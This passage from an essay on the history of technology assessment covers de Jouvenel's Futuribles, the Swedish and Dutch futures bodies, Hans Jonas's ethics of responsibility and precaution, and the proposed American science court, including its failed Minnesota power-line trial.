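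In November 1964 de Jouvenel presented the forum to a seminar at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that had grown out of work for the US Air Force. According to Andersson, de Jouvenel considered either a public agency whose independence the constitution would guarantee or "a free trade in conjectures" among independent establishments. He preferred the second. He was thinking of economists, who already published forecasts from institutes outside the state.

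He made this choice because he feared programmes that governments present as necessary. An official agency, however independent, would produce an official view of the future, and ministers could cite it as proof that they had no alternative. Several competing institutes would be harder to use in that way. But a free exchange has two weaknesses that an agency might avoid. Its forecasts need paying customers, who are likely to be governments, large firms and rich foundations, and nobody in power has to reply to the forecasts.

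De Jouvenel had moved in French fascist circles between the wars, and Andersson finds the same concern with order and authority in his later work, expressed in the language of free choice. She rejects the common view of *The Art of Conjecture* as a plea for an open future. De Jouvenel compared modern society to a school of fish that might dart off in an unexpected direction when frightened. His remedy was to let experts, chiefly political scientists, distinguish desirable futures from undesirable ones.

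Her reading helps explain why he gave ordinary citizens so little to do. They could follow the experts' debate, but he described no way for them to choose its subjects or question the speakers. His argument about timing still holds despite this criticism, because a programme is easier to change before a government adopts it, regardless of one's view of crowds.

### Futuribles

De Jouvenel had already started a small version of the forum, which he named Futuribles, a contraction of the French for "possible futures". According to The Spectator (1964), the first essays appeared in the spring of 1961 and drew an immediate and striking response in France. In *Futuribles*, de Jouvenel (1965) counted 83 published essays. Leading social scientists wrote them, on subjects including planning in India, workers' councils in Yugoslavia and the future of the peasantry in Eastern Europe. De Jouvenel maintained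 that there could be no science of the future, only rigorous ways of thinking about it. The group also held conferences, one of which brought a hundred specialists to Paris in 1965 to discuss how governments and citizens would deal with each other.

The project depended on money from the American Ford Foundation, which hoped to learn how democratic institutions would develop in Europe and in countries attracted to Marxist planning. De Jouvenel had met the foundation's officers through the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an anti-communist association of intellectuals that the CIA secretly funded. Andersson found that a Ford official and the Congress's liaison with the CIA directly supervised the planning of the essays. The free exchange of conjectures therefore had one main funder with strong political interests, and readers did not know about the CIA's role until newspapers exposed it in 1967.

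The sociologist Daniel Bell, whom the foundation sent to Paris in 1962, reported that de Jouvenel's interest in the future was philosophical and lacked practical application. *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (Andersson 2012) describes complaints at the foundation that he had strayed from studying democracy in particular countries. The foundation did not renew the grant when it ran out in 1967. De Jouvenel then turned to the French state planning agency, although he had conceived the forum as a counterweight to state planners.

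Futuribles published reasoned forecasts, often before any government programme did. But most of them appeared as separate essays, and readers had to combine them on their own. A standing institution needed steadier funding, and in 1972 two governments created bodies that had it.

### Sweden's Secretariat for Futures Studies

The Swedish and Dutch governments were responding to a wave of official interest in long-range forecasting, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had encouraged since the mid-1960s. Neither was copying de Jouvenel, but each adopted a different part of his ideas. *Governing the future* (Andersson and Keizer, 2014) compares the two bodies, and this difference makes the comparison a useful test of his ideas.

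In 1967 Sweden's Academy of Engineering Sciences proposed a government institute for technological forecasting and technology assessment. Critics on the left protested that the institute would give experts power over the country's future. Prime Minister Olof Palme then set up a working group under Alva Myrdal, a Social Democratic politician. Its members wanted researchers to describe several possible futures, including those favoured by groups with little influence, so that citizens could choose among them. They rejected neutral prediction as an aim, and also wanted futures studies to represent the interests of coming generations.

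The group circulated its report to trade unions, research institutes and civic organisations and held public hearings, and part of the text became a popular cartoon. The Secretariat for Futures Studies opened in the prime minister's office in February 1973, with instructions to promote public debate. Its first projects dealt with working life, international politics, natural resources and energy.

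Its best-known publication was *Solar vs Nuclear* (1978), which described two energy systems that Sweden could build. For each, the researchers set out whom the country would depend on, which later choices the technology would rule out and how society would change. They did not estimate which system was more likely. The report sold 25,000 copies, about one for every 330 Swedes, and Andersson and Keizer credit it with preparing the ground for the 1980 referendum on nuclear power. The public could compare the alternatives and the reasoning behind them before the vote, which was close to what de Jouvenel had wanted.

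The Secretariat was located inside the government, an arrangement he had warned against. The opposition Liberal Party objected that the Social Democratic government had created an agency to spread socialist visions of the future. Parliament gained a representative on the Secretariat in 1975. In 1979 a new non-socialist government moved it to an agency that oversaw the research councils, and in 1985 it became an independent institute. Each change made it more independent of the governing party but reduced its influence over policy.

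### The Dutch Scientific Council for Government Policy

The Dutch council began as a proposal for a powerful planning body inside the government. Its main promoter, the sociologist Evert Willem Hofstee, belonged to the OECD's science policy committee and wanted social scientists to advise ministers directly. A committee of professors and senior officials prepared the proposal, mostly in private. The Working Group 2000, an association of church members and left-wing academics, attacked it as a pact between policy-makers and experts over the future. The government decided the proposal went too far and set up a scientific council instead.

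Parliament passed the council's founding act in 1976, after adding several safeguards:

- The council would supply information, not advice.
- It would choose its own programme after consulting ministers and others.
- Its members would serve for five years, one year longer than the normal interval between elections.
- The government had to respond to each report within three months.
- Parliament could call meetings with the members, a right that it has seldom used.

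The Working Group 2000 had wanted the council to serve parliament instead of the government, an arrangement that several European countries later chose for technology assessment.

Formally, the council was nearly the constitutional agency that de Jouvenel had considered. The duty to respond was also something that his free trade lacked. But the council's first large study did not include the competing forecasts that he cared about. In 1973 the members set out to predict the future of Dutch society as a whole, with sub-studies of 16 fields. They could not fit the sub-studies together, so they extended current trends and assumed that nothing surprising would happen. The chairman admitted to the prime minister that they were "not capable of doing it differently".

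The finished report described two futures. In one the economy grew by about 3 per cent a year, and in the other growth fell gradually to zero by 2000. Prime Minister Joop den Uyl complained that it left out the possibility of social reaction or political change. After two more attempts in 1980 and 1983, which attracted little attention, the council stopped making such studies, but it remained a respected source of policy advice.

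Andersson and Keizer attribute the different results to public participation, which the Swedes sought and the Dutch largely left out. That may be part of the explanation, but the Swedes also had a far easier task, since they were comparing two energy systems while the Dutch were trying to forecast an entire society. A Dutch report on solar and nuclear power might have succeeded without any public hearings. The Dutch case does show that statutory independence is not enough when nobody knows how to make the forecast.

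### Jonas on the reach of technology

Jonas's argument begins with what people can damage. In *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973), a lecture he gave in Los Angeles in 1972, he quoted a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human skill. Men cross the winter sea, net its fish and wear away the earth with their ploughs, but the sea remains full and the earth unwearied. Jonas argued that as long as nature could recover from anything people did to it, ethics could be limited to how people treated their neighbours and contemporaries. An honest person needed no science to know how to behave, and nobody blamed him for the remote results of a well-meant act.

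Modern technology changed this because its effects spread over the planet, last for generations and are sometimes irreversible. They also accumulate, and each addition changes the conditions in which later people act, so experience becomes a poor guide. The early effects mostly look harmless because they are small. Leaded petrol is a good example, since no single driver put a dangerous amount of lead into the air.

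Jonas derived from this a duty to know, which requires people who can affect the distant future to try to find out how they are affecting it. They will not fully succeed, because the ability to predict a technology's consequences always lags behind the ability to build it. Admitting this ignorance is therefore part of the duty. In his words, "ignorance of the ultimate implications becomes itself a reason for responsible restraint".

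Jonas also proposed a new moral rule, which he contrasted with Immanuel Kant's. Kant told people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow, and he rejected a principle if willing this led to a contradiction. Jonas pointed out that a person could, without contradiction, want the present generation to be happy and humanity then to end. So he added a rule that the effects of an action must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He addressed it to governments more than to individuals, because only collective action has such far-reaching effects.

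The word "genuine" matters because Jonas was worried about changes to human beings as well as about their extinction. If medicine abolished ageing, for example, people would have to stop having children almost entirely, and hardly anyone would see the world for the first time. He raised similar doubts about controlling behaviour with drugs or electrodes and about redesigning human genes. An assessor applying the rule would therefore have to make a large value judgement about whether a very long-lived humanity was still genuine.

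In 1972 Jonas could not say why humanity ought to continue. "And here is where I get stuck," he told his audience. He tried to answer in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He argued there that living things have purposes, that this is good in itself, and that a newborn child's helplessness shows directly that one being can have a claim on another. Many philosophers deny that facts about nature can establish duties in this way. People who simply accept that humanity should survive can still consider his advice on how to decide.

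### Fear and the priority of the bad forecast

In the 1972 lecture, Jonas raised a second difficulty, about motives. Fear "can do the job", he said, when the consequences are close enough to hit the people who cause them, as it had in the campaign against strontium-90. But fear fails with distant harms, which mattered most to him. He thought that reverence for something sacred might restrain people, but that modern societies could no longer count on religion to provide it.

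In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas found another use for fear. The book sets out two preliminary duties. The first is to form an idea of technology's long-range effects. For this he wanted a science of hypothetical prediction that would work out where different courses of action might lead. The second is to summon a feeling that matches the idea. Nobody is naturally frightened by what may happen to strangers in two centuries, so people have to make a deliberate effort to be moved by it.

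Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear" because it uses fear to discover what people value. He argued that people recognise an evil more easily than a good, and often learn what matters to them only when they see it threatened. Someone who imagines a world of genetically designed servants, for instance, may discover a belief in human freedom that no list of moral principles had brought to mind. The forecast only has to be possible, not probable, because the aim is to learn what is at stake.

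A government needs more than that. It has to choose between forecasts that conflict, and Jonas conceded that long-range predictions would never be certain enough to decide the matter. He therefore proposed that where humanity's existence or essential character is at risk, the bad forecast should count for more than the good one. He gave three reasons:

1. Evolution works in small steps and can afford many mistakes, whereas technology takes large steps and leaves little time to correct them.
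2. Technical developments gather momentum, so people are free to choose the first step but much less free afterwards.
3. Humanity's inheritance, including its capacity for truth and freedom, is too valuable to risk for the sake of improvement.

The second reason is again the dilemma of control. Jonas also argued that nobody may gamble with the whole of humanity's future, because it does not belong to the gambler. He accepted some risk to other people's interests, since almost every action carries it and a ban on all such risks would forbid acting at all. He thought a statesman might rightly risk his nation's existence to save it from destruction, but never to improve a life that was already tolerable.

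### Who acts for the unborn?

Elected governments answer to living people. "The non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless," as Jonas put it, and by the time they can complain, those responsible will be dead. He concluded that representative government, working by its normal principles, was insufficient for the new task. This revived the old question of how wise people without a powerful interest behind them could influence a state. He did not answer it in the lecture, because he thought philosophers first had to work out what such people should say.

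*The Imperative of Responsibility* goes further and has troubled many readers. In it, Jonas asked whether capitalist or communist states were better placed to impose the sacrifices he expected to be necessary. He wrote that an autocratic government had real advantages, since it could order unpopular measures without the consent of those who would suffer from them. He thought that democracy was at least temporarily unsuited to the task because present interests dominate it, and that only an elite could take on this kind of responsibility. He even considered whether leaders might have to deceive the public about their reasons, as in Plato's "noble lie".

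Jonas was comparing possible emergency regimes, not recommending a constitution. The advantages depended on well-informed and well-intentioned rulers, and he said he weighed different forms of tyranny with reluctance. He did not end by choosing communism either. He doubted that communist governments would give up their own promise of material plenty, and he devoted much of the book to attacking the utopian hopes of the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch.

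Even in this limited form the argument is weak. An autocrat doesn't answer to voters, but he has interests of his own, and the unborn have no more power over him than over an elected government. He is also likely to hear fewer warnings, because people who report bad news take a risk. Soviet planners diverted rivers to grow cotton and dried up most of the Aral Sea without facing an opposition party or a free press. De Jouvenel's fear applies here too, since a ruler who claims to be saving the human race is making the strongest possible appeal to "the needs of our time". The Swedish working group at least pointed to a democratic alternative, in which public researchers bring the interests of later generations into the debate and voters still decide.

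### When refusing is also dangerous

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known objection to rules of this kind, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He criticized the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires a government to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is uncertain and the cost high. He argued that this principle forbids every option, including regulation, because regulation carries risks as well. Banning nuclear power may cause more coal to be burned. Requiring long trials for a new medicine leaves some patients to die while they wait, and rejecting genetically modified crops may mean giving up food that poor countries need.

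Sunstein used human psychology to explain why the principle seems useful. People notice risks that are vivid, familiar or new, and overlook the risks of guarding against them. They also dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and tend to think of nature as benevolent. On this account, people who use a heuristics of fear will notice the danger that is easiest to imagine, which may not be the worst.

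Jonas's rule is narrower than the one Sunstein attacked. It applies only when humanity's existence or essential character is at risk, so it does not require a government to withhold a medicine or a crop with ordinary side effects. The objection still applies when both choices could end in catastrophe. Research on dangerous viruses could cause one, but a society that refused all such research might be defenceless in a later epidemic. The rule gives no way to choose between these two forecasts.

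Part of an answer is that a government that postpones a technology can usually adopt it later, but nobody can undo an extinction. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the example of building on wild land to show that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when people expect to learn more.

A technology can be worth delaying even if adopting it now would do more good than harm on average. Suppose a technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, in which case it brings a benefit of 100 in each of the next two decades. Otherwise it brings no benefit and causes irreversible damage of 1,200. Adopting it now is worth 60 on average (90 per cent of 200, minus 10 per cent of 1,200), and refusing it for ever is worth nothing. But if a decade of research would reveal whether it is safe, waiting is worth 90 on average (90 per cent of 100), because the government would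 adopt the technology only if it were safe and would still get one decade of benefits.

The argument for waiting has limits. In the same calculation, if the need is urgent and a safe technology would bring 150 in the first decade, adopting it now is worth 105 and waiting is still worth 90. Waiting also has no advantage if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Refusing a technology can also be irreversible, because people who die for lack of a treatment do not benefit from its later approval.

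Jonas would have rejected any such calculation, since he refused to put a value on humanity's future. But if a loss is unlimited, even the smallest probability of it is decisive, and an imaginative person can describe how almost any invention might end the world. To be usable, his rule needs a standard for deciding which bad forecasts are credible. Sunstein accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments also considered the cost and dangers of the precautions. He and Jonas are therefore closer on extreme cases than their general positions suggest, and both would need an assessment body to decide which cases are extreme.

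### Jonas and the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is older than Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, though writers on the principle often name him as its philosopher, especially in Germany and France. West German environmental policy already included a *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight, in the early 1970s, and the country's clean air law of 1974 required precautions against harmful pollution. German officials brought the idea into international talks on the North Sea in the 1980s. In 1992 governments adopted a version of it in the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development.

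Jonas's 1972 lecture contains a very similar thought about ignorance and restraint, but the similarity alone does not show that German officials had read it. His influence on public debate is easier to establish. His book sold extremely well in Germany for a work of philosophy, and in 1987 he received the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade, one of the country's main public honours for a writer. The book probably gave people a moral justification for a rule that lawyers and officials had already developed for practical reasons.

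The legal principle is also less demanding than Jonas's rule. The Rio Declaration refers to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage, so governments can weigh the expense. It applies to a polluted river as well as to the end of humanity. Jonas gave priority to the bad forecast in far fewer cases, but in those cases he allowed no gain to outweigh the risk.

### Comparing forecasts and feeling a distant harm

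De Jouvenel and Jonas both regarded foresight as a moral duty for anyone with public power. *Political Science and Prevision* (de Jouvenel, 1965) defines public power as "concentrated means of affecting the future". The two disagreed about what the rest of the public had to learn. De Jouvenel wanted citizens to see several forecasts, with the reasoning behind each, and to become suspicious of anyone who claimed that only one course was possible. Jonas feared that people could understand a forecast and remain unmoved because the victims were too far away.

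The Cornell surveys of 1946 give Jonas some support, since most of the Americans who were not worried about the bomb accepted that it was dangerous. But many of them felt powerless, and worrying more would not have helped them unless someone had also given them a decision to make. Swedish voters were given such a decision in 1980, after the Secretariat had described what each choice would involve.

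The two kinds of teaching can also work against each other. A reader who compares forecasts carefully may conclude that experts disagree and stop worrying, as the makers of leaded petrol hoped people would. A frightened reader may stop comparing forecasts, and then has no defence against a leader who offers a single programme. De Jouvenel offered no remedy for indifference, and Jonas came close to giving up on the public's judgement when he considered a noble lie.

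## The science court

Bertrand de Jouvenel wanted experts to contradict one another in public, but nobody at his surmising forum would have ruled on who was right. American lawyers already used an adversary procedure, in which opposing sides argue their case and question each other before someone neutral. In the late 1960s several Americans proposed using it to assess new technologies. The best-known proposal was the science court, a public hearing in which scientists would argue opposite sides of a technical question before a panel that would give a finding. A White House task force drew up a procedure for one in 1976, and the governor of Minnesota tried to hold one the next year, but it never took place.

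### An agency to argue against new technologies

Harold Green, a law professor at George Washington University, presented an early version of the science court idea to a seminar there in 1969. *Technology Assessment* (Kasper, 1969) includes his paper and a summary of the discussion. Congress was then considering a bill for a board of experts that would weigh a technology's benefits against its risks and report a balanced conclusion. Green thought that the board's authority would discourage public debate and do nothing to correct the real imbalance between a technology's backers and its critics. In his view, every technology has backers with the money and motive to describe its benefits. People who worry about the risks are usually disorganised, and most of the experts who could help them favour the technology. These critics therefore argue from incomplete information and are easy to discredit.

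Green proposed an agency whose only job would be to look for risks and press them on Congress and the public, as a "responsible devil's advocate". He preferred to attach it to Congress, like the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, so that it could demand information from the government. Its staff would write in plain language, which would force a technology's supporters to do the same. Members of Congress would decide, under pressure from voters who had heard both sides. Green did not want a formal trial or a verdict.

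Green worried most about technologies that the government paid for. A private firm has to consider lawsuits and the price of insurance, which discourage some dangerous projects. With nuclear power, insurers would cover at most $82 million of the public's losses from an accident, while a government laboratory had estimated that a serious one might cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress removed this obstacle by adding $500 million of public money and abolishing liability above the total of $582 million.

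One member of the seminar said that Green proposed "nothing less than the complete destruction of civilization" and compared him to a jackass kicking down a barn. Another answered that a jackass occasionally kicks in the right direction. Green had expected a milder complaint, that an agency that reported only bad news would frighten people unduly. He replied that promoters had more money and at least equal access to the public, and that people in a democracy may refuse benefits for any reason, "rational or irrational".

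This reply does not address credibility. An agency that had to argue against everything would have warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but also about many harmless products, and its listeners would have had no way to tell which warnings were sound. Someone would still have had to judge each one.

Louis Mayo, the lawyer who chaired the seminar series, was more cautious about borrowing from the courts. His *Scientific Method, Adversarial System and Technology Assessment* divides assessment into an "effects phase", for identifying and measuring what a technology does, and an "evaluative phase", for judging whether those effects are desirable. He treated adversary procedure as one technique among several, alongside panel discussions and research studies. He pointed out that lawsuits usually concern something that has already happened. The dispute between the parties largely defines the issue,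 and the court hears only evidence relevant to it. Mayo wanted assessors to look ahead and, where possible, to consider all of a technology's social effects.

### Kantrowitz's proposal

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who ran the Avco Everett Research Laboratory in Massachusetts, published his "Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment" in the journal *Science* in 1967. He was concerned with what he called mixed decisions, which are partly scientific and partly moral or political, and often have to be made by governments before scientists agree. Jurs (2010) explains in *Science Court* that Kantrowitz distrusted the usual advisory committees because their members often arrived with settled opinions and did not have to account for them in public. He proposed that governments separate the scientific part of a decision from the rest, that nobody act as both advocate and judge, and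 that the judges publish their conclusions.

The article attracted little attention. In 1975 Kantrowitz published a fuller version of the proposal, in which advocates would cross-examine each other and a permanent group of distinguished scientists would devote themselves to judging. By then the sociologist Allan Mazur had independently suggested much the same procedure. He had studied the disputes over nuclear power and the fluoridation of drinking water, and found that the experts on each side mostly failed to address the other side's arguments.

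The journalist Daniel Greenberg coined the name in an article that Mazur calls snide in *The Science Court* (1993). The *New York Times* illustrated the idea with laboratory instruments dressed in judges' robes, and critics soon wrote of a "supreme court" of science. Mazur thought the name did lasting damage because it suggested an authority that could decide what was true, as the Church had tried to do with Galileo.

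In 1976 President Ford's administration set up a task force with Kantrowitz as chairman and Mazur as a member. Its interim report described a procedure of seven steps:

1. The organisers choose a policy question that the government currently has to decide and that involves a technical dispute.
2. They invite interested groups to apply to argue each side, and select a "case manager" for each, much as a government selects contractors.
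3. They appoint at least three judges, who are capable scientists from neighbouring fields with no connection to the dispute. A referee keeps the procedure fair.
4. Each case manager submits written statements of fact, with evidence. Statements about what the government ought to do are not allowed.
5. Each side accepts or challenges the other's statements. The referee tries to settle disagreements by getting the wording clearer.
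6. The case managers argue over the remaining statements at a public hearing and cross-examine each other.
7. The judges publish a report. It lists the statements that both sides accept, gives findings on the contested ones, and identifies those on which existing knowledge allows no finding.

The judges would not recommend policy. Kantrowitz wanted them to come from related fields because they could still follow the evidence, while specialists in the disputed subject would probably have taken a side already. The task force asked the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, to pay for a first case.

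### A power line as a test case

Mazur tested the written stages on a plan to build 765-kilovolt power lines in upstate New York. The policy question was whether to build the lines, and the technical question was whether their electric and magnetic fields would harm people living nearby. Mazur refereed between Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse and believed the fields were dangerous, and four experts who did not. The two camps had testified at the same official hearings but had rarely communicated directly.

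*Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker 1981) prints the first list of factual claims. Becker and Marino stated that such fields can cause biological effects in people, that the lines would probably do so, and that nobody could show any of these likely effects to be harmless. Their opponents objected that these claims were vague and impossible to refute. Mazur illustrates the problem with imaginary campaigners who say that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year has harmful effects. Researchers can test for any number of diseases and find nothing, but there will always be another to test for. Judges could therefore never reject the claim, and the public might conclude that apple juice was suspect.

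Becker and Marino then rewrote their list. They now claimed that people exposed to the field of a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from a similar unexposed group in growth, biological stress, nervous and cardiovascular function, and behaviour. They gave measures for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. A study could now show their claims to be wrong. Two of the opposing experts found the list specific enough to disagree with. Another still thought it "almost impossible to judge", because it did not specify the strength of the field or give a complete list of measures.

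The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding by accident. Becker and Marino had thought that one of their opponents considered it impossible for weak fields to have any biological effect, but he told Mazur that he didn't believe this.

Mazur's trial stopped there. At a hearing, the utilities' side would have asked Becker and Marino how closely the exposure in any animal experiments matched that of people near a line, and whether other laboratories had repeated the experiments. Marino could have asked his opponents how large an effect their studies might have missed. If the line raised the rate of some illness from 10 to 15 cases per 1,000 people, a study comparing 1,000 exposed people with 1,000 unexposed people would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in six. A witness could truthfully say that such a study had found no significant effect, and it would take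 a good cross-examiner to show that the study would probably have missed an increase of that size.

The judges might have reported that existing studies could not show whether the field affected growth or behaviour. The state's Public Service Commission would then have had to decide whether to build the line, move it or wait for more research.

The revised list did not mention cancer. In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children who had died of cancer in the Denver area were more likely than other children to have lived near high-current wiring. In 2002 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified power-frequency magnetic fields as "possibly carcinogenic", mainly because several studies had found more leukaemia among children in the homes with the strongest fields. Nobody has shown that the fields cause it. Judges in 1977 could therefore have ruled correctly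 on every statement they were given without considering the question that later worried people most.

The hearing never took place because the experts who considered the lines safe refused to take part. One called the adversary approach "anti-science". Others feared that a public debate would make Marino's arguments look more respectable than they were, or that an untried court might contradict bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. They had little to gain, since official opinion was already on their side. Mazur saw the same pattern in his other trials, where the side losing the political fight always wanted a science court and the winning side had to be persuaded.

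### Why the Minnesota court never sat

In September 1976 about 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters met at Leesburg, Virginia, to discuss the task force's plan. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as the plan's most famous critic but ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed one. Jimmy Carter replaced Ford as president that month. He had expressed sympathy for the idea, but his administration did not pursue it, which left Minnesota as the best remaining chance for a trial.

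Two electricity cooperatives wanted to build a 400-kilovolt direct-current line across the west of the state. According to Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, federal agencies would not let the line follow the interstate highways because it would be "unsightly", and state agencies kept it out of wildlife areas, so the cooperatives planned to run it diagonally across farmers' fields. State officials held 23 public hearings on the route and granted a construction permit in June 1976, but the farmers continued to resist.

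The new governor, Rudy Perpich, called in a mediator, but the talks soon reached an impasse. Perpich's staff divided the dispute into three issues: payments to the farmers, the legality of the route, and health and safety. They thought the legislature and the ordinary courts could deal with the first two, and in March 1977 Perpich proposed a science court for health and safety. Officials at the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to fund it.

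*Chronology of Power Line Controversy* (Helland, 1978) records what followed. On 30 September 1977 the state supreme court ruled unanimously for the cooperatives. On 19 November the governor met groups opposing the line, who agreed to a science court without insisting that construction stop in the meantime. Eleven days later the cooperatives rejected the court and suggested an ordinary scientific advisory committee. They changed their minds on 19 December. The next day the opponents decided to support the court only if construction stopped.

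By January the governor had authorised up to 175 state troopers for one county, and the police were arresting protesters almost daily. On the 17th his office held a meeting in Minneapolis to begin selecting case managers. It had invited the cooperatives' officials and the opponents, but the opponents did not come. That day, near the village of Villard, police arrested fourteen of them in a clash that injured state troopers.

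The opponents' change of position is understandable, because every week of construction made the line harder to stop. A long hearing without a moratorium would have helped the cooperatives even if the judges eventually found a danger. This is an example of the dilemma of control. The cooperatives promised to lower the voltage or even dismantle the line if anyone proved it hazardous, but the farmers would first have had to live beside it and trust the cooperatives to keep their promise.

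The two sides also disagreed about what the court should consider. The farmers wanted it to examine whether the state needed the line, which other routes were possible, how the line would affect farming and whether the cooperatives should be able to take land by compulsory purchase. They also wanted the governor to be the judge instead of a panel of scientists. Perpich refused both requests in spring 1978, and the plan collapsed. The cooperatives completed the line, and opponents later toppled some of its towers.

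Barry Casper, a physicist at a local college, and the political scientist Paul Wellstone interviewed the protesters. They concluded that the farmers had always objected more to losing land without their consent, for a need they doubted, than to any risk to health. In their view, the farmers emphasised health partly because official procedures, such as environmental impact statements, let them raise it, and partly because an uncertain threat helps to recruit supporters. A member of the governor's staff disagreed and told Physics Today that health and safety were "by far, the major issues voiced". Both accounts may be accurate, since people can mostly voice one complaint while caring more about another. Casper later took the protesters' side and ran for lieutenant governor in 1978 alongside Alice Tripp, one of the farmers. They won 20 per cent of the vote in the Democratic primary.

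Kantrowitz argued that Minnesota had not tested his idea, because no court had sat and the dispute was too far advanced when Governor Perpich proposed one. He also pointed out that the governor could not compel anyone to take part. These are fair points about the procedure, but people rarely propose a special court before a dispute becomes serious, and by then at least one side usually has a reason to stay away.

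### Selecting the facts

Casper had already argued in 1976 that nobody could choose the significant questions without making political judgments. He thought a hearing confined to scientific facts was "just the reverse" of what the country needed, because the facts mattered only in relation to the decision being made. Kantrowitz replied that a wider public forum could debate need, land and ways of life, as long as a science court handled only the scientific basis of each issue.

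Mazur considered the objection a "red herring". He accepted that values influence all research to some degree, and wanted to remove only the blatant influences that lead supporters of rival policies to report different facts. He found that it was always possible to ask whether chemicals leaking from Love Canal, a waste dump in New York State, had made the neighbours ill, without first deciding what anyone owed them.

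His trials show that a referee can turn a loaded claim into a testable one, but they do not address Casper's objection, which was about which claims reach the referee. The Minnesota farmers could have accepted every finding about electric fields and still felt ignored in the hearing.

The procedure would also have left the standard of proof to the judges. Carl Cranor, a philosopher who contributed to a symposium on the science court in the journal RISK (1993), has argued elsewhere that scientists normally guard more carefully against false alarms than against missed hazards. That makes sense in a laboratory, where a false result can mislead later research, but a health agency may have good reason to do the opposite. Mazur and colleagues imagine a study that finds more colon cancer among people exposed to radiation, where chance alone would produce so large a difference 6 times in 100. Judges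 who applied the conventional limit of 5 in 100 would have to reject the claim, although the result suggests that radiation caused cancers. They could avoid much of this problem by reporting the size of the effect and its uncertainty, and letting officials decide how much evidence is enough.

### Arguing to win

The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin and several lawyers objected that advocates try to win, and that the procedure would be very expensive. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, thought adversary hearings were "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth because lawyers had designed them largely to be fair to the parties. Sheila Jasanoff argued in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her book on scientific advisers, that cross-examination is good at exposing the assumptions behind a scientific claim. Every claim has some, so a determined questioner can make sound research look arbitrary, and advisers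 then have no agreed way to restore its credibility.

Kantrowitz answered that scientists in public disputes already behave like advocates, and that a formal procedure would at least make them answer their opponents. A similar method also worked fairly well in spring 1977, when federal energy officials used it to evaluate eleven alternative designs for fusion reactors. Advocates defended each design, critics looked for its weaknesses, and a panel scored the physics, the engineering and the usefulness of the finished reactor. The organiser reported that the participants "behaved much more like scientists than lawyers", and that some critics changed their minds when they saw convincing evidence, although others did not take their role seriously enough.

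Those scientists all wanted fusion to succeed, and their single funder could impose the procedure. Participants in Kantrowitz's later hearings, on Love Canal at Berkeley and on missile defence at Dartmouth College, behaved as they would in a university seminar. A trial closer to a real decision was received less well. The Federation of American Scientists organised it to advise the World Bank on a policy related to global warming, and a participant wrote in The Scientist's *Science Court* of coming away "much discouraged" by its litigious, adversarial nature. The method seems to work best among people who would probably have listened to each other anyway.

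A hearing with two sides can also make the evidence look evenly divided. In 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, proposed a public contest between two teams of scientists over climate change, although the great majority of climate scientists were already on one side. The White House stopped the plan. Kantrowitz's judges could have said that one side had the better evidence, but viewers who watched only the debate might have become less certain.

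### The power of the judges

The biologist Barry Commoner called the proposal "a very serious attempt to reintroduce authoritarianism in science". Critics asked whether little-known scientists would dare to challenge the court, and whether researchers who held a minority view would lose their grants. Nelkin doubted that anyone could find judges without a predisposition, and warned that readers would treat the findings as final and overlook the caveats. Casper saw no need for scientific judges, because he thought officials and citizens could weigh the arguments themselves, especially if they were involved early enough.

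Kantrowitz replied that experts already had this power and used it in private. His judges would hear the best opposing case in public, publish their reasoning and leave policy to elected officials. He later blamed the proposal's failure on politicians and their scientific advisers, who praised new procedures but would not create "an institution that might not be easy to control".

He was right that a published finding is easier to challenge than confidential advice, but a finding can have power without legal force. If the judges in Minnesota had declared the line safe, the farmers would have found it much harder to raise any other objection, because the governor had put health at the centre of the dispute.

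Mazur eventually gave up the judges because opposing experts turned out to disagree about far less than they had supposed. Nobody could yet settle any of the few disagreements that remained, usually for lack of data, so a panel would only have reported that it did not know. By 1993 he preferred a form of mediation in which a referee helps the two sides write down what they agree on and what they still dispute. He recommended it for universities and no longer thought a national court was realistic.

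Two such lists would be useful to a legislator, and they avoid most of the objections to the court. But Mazur's conclusion rests on a few small trials. Sometimes one side is wrong and will not admit it, as happened for decades with the makers of leaded petrol. In such a dispute a mediator could only record the disagreement, whereas a panel could tell the public which side had the evidence.

### Two philosophical revisions

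Critics had objected that the court excluded values and gave scientists too much authority. In *Science Policy, Ethics, and Economic Methodology* (1985), the American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette proposed a "technology tribunal" that would deal with the first complaint and part of the second. Its participants would argue openly about ethical assumptions and methods as well as facts, and non-scientists would help judge. She also wanted analysts to prepare several assessments of the same project, each using different ethical weights. One might simply add up costs and benefits, while another gave extra weight to harm to the poor.

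Her tribunal could have heard the Minnesota farmers' case in full. One side could have argued that cheaper electricity for many customers justified the loss of some farmland, and the other that the cooperatives had no right to take land without consent. Evidence cannot settle that disagreement, so the decision would depend heavily on who sat on the tribunal. A panel that rules on ethics also has more power than one that rules only on electric fields, and needs a better claim to represent the public.

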